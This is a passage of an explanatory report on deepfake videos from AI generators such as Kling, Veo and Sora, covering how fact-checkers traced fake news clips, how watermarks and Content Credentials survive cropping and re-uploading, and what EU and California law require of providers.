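The unauthorised Wu Yue skincare advertisement, which nobody has traced to Kling, carried an AI label that the seller could cite as proof of honesty. But a buyer who noticed the label might reasonably have thought that Wu had licensed an AI version of herself, as celebrities sometimes do. The label disclosed that the video was made with AI but omitted the most important fact, that Wu had not agreed to it. A larger label would have had the same defect. Kling's rules would be only somewhat better suited to such a case. They prohibit invented brand partnerships and infringements of personality rights, but they do not require an advertiser to show that the person on screen agreed.

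In February 2026, after complaints about realistic imitations, ByteDance set a more direct limit by restricting the use of real people's pictures and videos as references in Seedance 2.0. This kind of rule applies before a clip is made, so it does not depend on a viewer noticing a label or a victim finding the right email address. But it also blocks a filmmaker whose actor has agreed, unless the company offers a way to prove consent.

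Such a limit is also difficult to enforce. The input pictures for the *Stranger Things* clip were probably AI-generated, so a filter that rejected only genuine photographs would have let them through. A filter that recognises famous faces could have stopped them, but it would not protect a private person whose face it cannot recognise. To protect that person, Kling would have to ask for evidence of consent whenever someone uploads a realistic face.

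## Fake news footage and the marks used by Google and OpenAI

Fact-checkers have traced several fake news clips to tools from Google and OpenAI, largely because both companies mark their video in ways that outsiders can recognise. Confirmed cases involving Kling are hard to find.

### The strike clip with a Kuaishou mark

On 10 March 2026 an account on X posted a video of a supposed strike on an American military base in Jordan or the Gulf and presented it as a leak from China. Malashenko (2026) concluded in *Video Purporting To Show Strike On U.S. Military Base* that AI had generated it. The American flag had no stars, one soldier had no hand, and another person's arm vanished as they began to run. Two recent detection models on the DeepFake-o-meter service flagged frames as AI-generated, and another detector, Sightengine, gave a 75% to 99% probability of AI generation.

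The video also had a Chinese watermark naming Kuaishou that moved from the top left corner to the bottom right. Malashenko mentioned that Kuaishou owns Kling but did not attribute the clip to it.

The mark is poor evidence that Kling made the clip. Short-video apps commonly stamp their name on copies that users save, and the stamp typically changes corners. Kuaishou's app hosts real footage and clips from any generator, so its stamp would show only that a copy had passed through the app. Kling's own logo reads "Kling AI". Someone could also have added the Kuaishou mark to make the story of a Chinese leak more believable.

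The clip may never have been on Kuaishou. Malashenko could not find it there but found a copy on NetEase, another Chinese site, with a note that it came from the internet and that readers should verify it. The video's length doesn't show whether Kling was used. It ran for at least 53 seconds and Kling clips lasted up to 15 seconds at the time, so someone using Kling would have had to join at least four clips or extend one in several passes. People who make long videos with other generators often have to do the same.

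Kling is therefore one plausible source among several. The original file might settle the question, because a Kling 3.0 file would probably contain the Chinese AIGC metadata field. Kuaishou could also search its own records.

### Two fakes about the Nepal flood

On 26 August 2026 a flash flood hit the border between Nepal and Tibet, killing more than 1,000 people. Thousands of people shared a video of a huge wave destroying houses and sweeping away cars, with captions implying that it showed the disaster. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* reported that the video contained SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The video also had visible errors, with motorbikes and red containers appearing and disappearing, and people who seemed to walk towards the wave.

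The evidence of origin is much stronger here than for the strike clip. Visual errors and general AI detectors can show that a video is artificial, but they rarely show which company's model made it. A SynthID watermark narrows the possible sources to tools that use it.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that the check covers files that Google's tools created or edited, so a positive result does not prove that a whole video is fake. Someone could alter a small part of a real flood video with a Google tool and then use the result to argue that the whole recording was fake. The vanishing motorbikes make it very unlikely that the clip Full Fact examined was real footage edited in this way.

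Another post claimed that an F-16 fighter jet had caused the flood by bombing a dam. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Does NOT Show F-16 Causing Nepal Floods*, found that the video joined 21 seconds of AI-generated footage to 26 seconds of real security-camera footage of the disaster. The AI-generated part had been online since at least 10 May, more than three months before the flood. An older copy on Facebook had an AI watermark in the upper left corner and a creator's mark reading "GEM", both of which were cropped out of the later version.

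Thompson did not need to know which generator made the clip, because a video published in May cannot show an event in August. The same check works on Kling clips and on old real footage that someone passes off as new.

Fact-checkers can sometimes identify both the tool used to make a fake video and the person who made it. In April 2026 Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, used SynthID to trace a fake war clip to Google's video model. It then found the creator's Facebook account through the name "Nanang Kocim", which was visible in the clip.

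### The factory-worker memes

In 2025, during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, videos of obese, exhausted Americans sewing underwear and assembling iPhones circulated. Some versions put Trump, Vice-President JD Vance or Elon Musk on the production line. The producer Erik Barmack wrote in *China's AI Made Slick Memes of Fat U.S. Workers* that the videos "bear the hallmarks of Kling AI", but acknowledged that the precise tool was unknown.

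That attribution is based on appearance, which is weak evidence when even TokenRhythm's statistical classifiers were not reliable enough to support an accusation. The memes are also a poor example of false news. The versions with politicians are deepfakes, but they were satire, and few viewers would have believed that the vice-president had really been filmed at a sewing machine.

A statement from the video's creator is better evidence of which tool was used. Wang's *Viral Video of Chinese “Robot Soldier” is AI-Generated, Not Real Military Footage* identified ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as the source of a fake military clip because the original creator had named the tool.

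The shortage of similar findings about Kling does not show that people rarely use it for fake news, because Kling clips are harder to identify. A fact-checker can test a suspected Google clip for SynthID within minutes by uploading it to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Kling has no equivalent test, so fact-checkers are likely to describe a Kling clip that has lost its logo as "AI-generated" without naming the tool. Counting fact-checks by tool would therefore overstate Google's share of fake news footage and understate Kling's.

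### What Google puts on its videos

Google puts three marks on output from Veo, its main video generator. The most durable is SynthID, which according to Annie Lab goes into everything that Google's AI tools make or modify. The public got access to the SynthID detector fairly recently. Around the time Veo 3 launched, The Citizen's guide *How to tell if a video was made* reported that only early testers could use it.

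Google also attaches Content Credentials, the signed metadata described earlier. Google Cloud lists versions of Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 among the models whose output Google signs automatically. Under the standard, even an AI-generated video counts as "authentic" if its credentials are valid.

The third mark is a small visible "Veo" in the bottom right corner. When Annie Lab (2025) checked a clip with that logo, it also confirmed the origin through Google's image search, which described the material as "Made with Google AI".

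At launch, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could make Veo 3 videos without the visible logo in Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, according to The Citizen. Kling also lets paying users remove its logo, but the Google subscribers' videos still contain SynthID.

### OpenAI's marks, and the gap in its checker

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, used a different combination. In the *Sora 2 System Card*, the company promised Content Credentials on every video, a moving visible watermark on downloads from its website and app, and internal tools for recognising Sora's output. By March 2026 it was promising visible watermarks on "many" videos rather than all downloads (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). Users who uploaded a photograph of a real person had to declare that the person had consented, and OpenAI said the resulting videos would always have a watermark when shared. Kling's general rules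 do not require such a declaration.

One user's test suggests that OpenAI did not fully keep its promise. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes a check of Sora 2 downloads with two Content Credentials tools. Videos with the visible watermark had no credentials, but videos that a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan downloaded without it did. If this was typical, cropping the watermark out of an ordinary download left a file with neither mark. The test covered only the desktop web version, and OpenAI may have changed the system later.

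OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back. Existing Sora clips can still circulate.

In May 2026, OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images and opened a public verification tool. It added audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). SynthID is therefore no longer exclusive to Google's products, but OpenAI's tool looks specifically for watermarks from OpenAI.

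OpenAI says the tool currently supports images, audio files and PDFs, but does not list video. A journalist with a suspected Sora clip can look for a visible logo or surviving credentials, but OpenAI keeps its most useful video-search tools internal. Google's public check is better suited to fake news footage.

Nothing comparable has turned up for Kling: no announcement of Content Credentials, an invisible watermark or a public detector.

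### What survives copying and uploading

Suppose someone exports a clip with all four kinds of mark, crops out the logo, saves the clip at lower quality and uploads it to a social network. The table gives the likely result after each step, based on how the marks work rather than on a test of any one product.

| Step | Visible logo | Ordinary metadata label | Content Credentials | Invisible watermark |
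|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Present | Present | Valid | Readable |
| Crop in an ordinary editor | Gone | Often lost | Lost or invalid | Usually readable |
| Re-encode at lower quality | Gone | Usually lost | Lost | Often readable, but weaker |
| Upload | Gone | Usually lost | Lost | Readable unless the changes were too heavy |

Content Credentials are fragile partly by design. According to Google Cloud, validation fails after any change made with a tool that does not support the standard. This protects the record from tampering, but an innocent edit can also break it.

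Invisible watermarks last longer but can still fail. OpenAI lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the possible causes, but gives no failure rates. Because these watermarks can fail, OpenAI does not treat a negative result from its tool as evidence that a file came from elsewhere.

By the end of this example, a Veo clip would probably still have SynthID. A Kling 3.0 clip would probably have no mark an outsider could use, since its known marks are the logo and the AIGC field. If the person had reposted the clip without cropping it, the Kling logo could be more useful than SynthID, because everyone could still see the logo, while SynthID would help only people who thought to check for it.

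Platforms often lose or ignore the metadata. In a test for Indicator, saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on for labels. Cropping also prevented labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a 61% labelling rate for uploads that still carried provenance signals, so the rate is probably lower for clips that have already passed through several accounts.

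### Visible marks that did not stop the deception

Sora and Veo clips have misled people even with visible watermarks. In November 2025, a video of a smiling riot policeman pepper-spraying a woman circulated as real footage. Miller (2025), in *Video Of Smiling Riot Policeman Pepper Spraying Woman With Shaved Head*, found Sora watermarks on it and traced it to an account that otherwise mostly posted improbable videos of wild animals. A month earlier, an X user presented a video with a Veo watermark as footage of a British protest against President Trump, according to Briceño (2025), in *Video that supposedly shows ‘No Kings’ protest in the United Kingdom*.

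Viewers may not notice the logo if it is too faint, or may not recognise it if they have never heard of the product. Tsek.ph's *AI fakes duel over Sara Duterte impeachment in Philippines* describes two Veo clips, one for and one against the vice-president's impeachment, both with a barely visible watermark. The clip supporting impeachment, which drew millions of views, shows an elderly fish seller scolding senators for failing to hold a trial.

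Disclosure may not change a viewer's opinion either. Ronald dela Rosa, who once enforced former president Rodrigo Duterte's drug war, said, "Even if it's AI… I agree with the point." A label corrects a false belief about a video's origin but has much less effect on someone who likes the video for its argument.

Invisible marks also only help if someone looks for them. Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large ‘pro-Palestine’ demo in Japan* reports that a team led by the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid extracted SynthID from both the picture and the sound of a video said to show a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Japan. This was good evidence that a Google tool had been used, but it came after people had already shared the video. Platforms could check for SynthID at upload, before anyone sees the video.

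### What European law requires of Kling

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI video generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, while older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both deadlines have passed, so the duty now covers Kling 4.0, released in October, as well as Kling 3.0, released in February.

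The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so Kling's Chinese ownership does not exempt it.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes Article 50(2), which requires marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The AIGC field found in a Kling 3.0 file is machine-readable, but it would be hard to call robust if an ordinary re-save removes it. Kling may have added other marks since, and a regulator would also have to consider the cost and the state of the art. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

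A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. It generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so metadata alone would probably not be enough. Google and OpenAI have signed it. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, does not include Kuaishou or Kling, or the American companies Adobe and Runway. Companies may lawfully decline to sign, but they must then show the authorities that their own measures are adequate, according to the Commission.

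The duty to tell viewers about a deepfake falls on the deployer, the person or organisation using the system, rather than on Kling. The EU's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fake places and events, so it would cover the strike clip even if nobody in it were identifiable. However, the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the duty does not apply to many hobbyists.

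Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A general video generator such as Kling can fall under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives filters, abuse detection and a process for acting on complaints as examples of safeguards. Kling's published rules have no dedicated complaints procedure for intimate images, although that alone would not prove a breach. The ban does not cover partial nudity that leaves intimate parts hidden, so a fake video of a real woman dancing in her underwear could fall outside it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

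### California's detector requirement

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, goes further than the EU on public detection. It covers makers of generative AI systems that are available in California and have more than one million monthly users or visitors. Kling probably qualifies, since Sensor Tower estimated it had 7.7 million monthly users in January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

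The law requires the company to provide a free public tool that checks whether its own system made or altered a picture, video or sound recording. The company must also let users add a visible label, and it must put a hidden disclosure in the file. As far as technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and must be very difficult to remove. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

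The law also covers businesses that license a developer's system, which matters for Kling because much of its revenue comes from indirect sales. The developer must require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.
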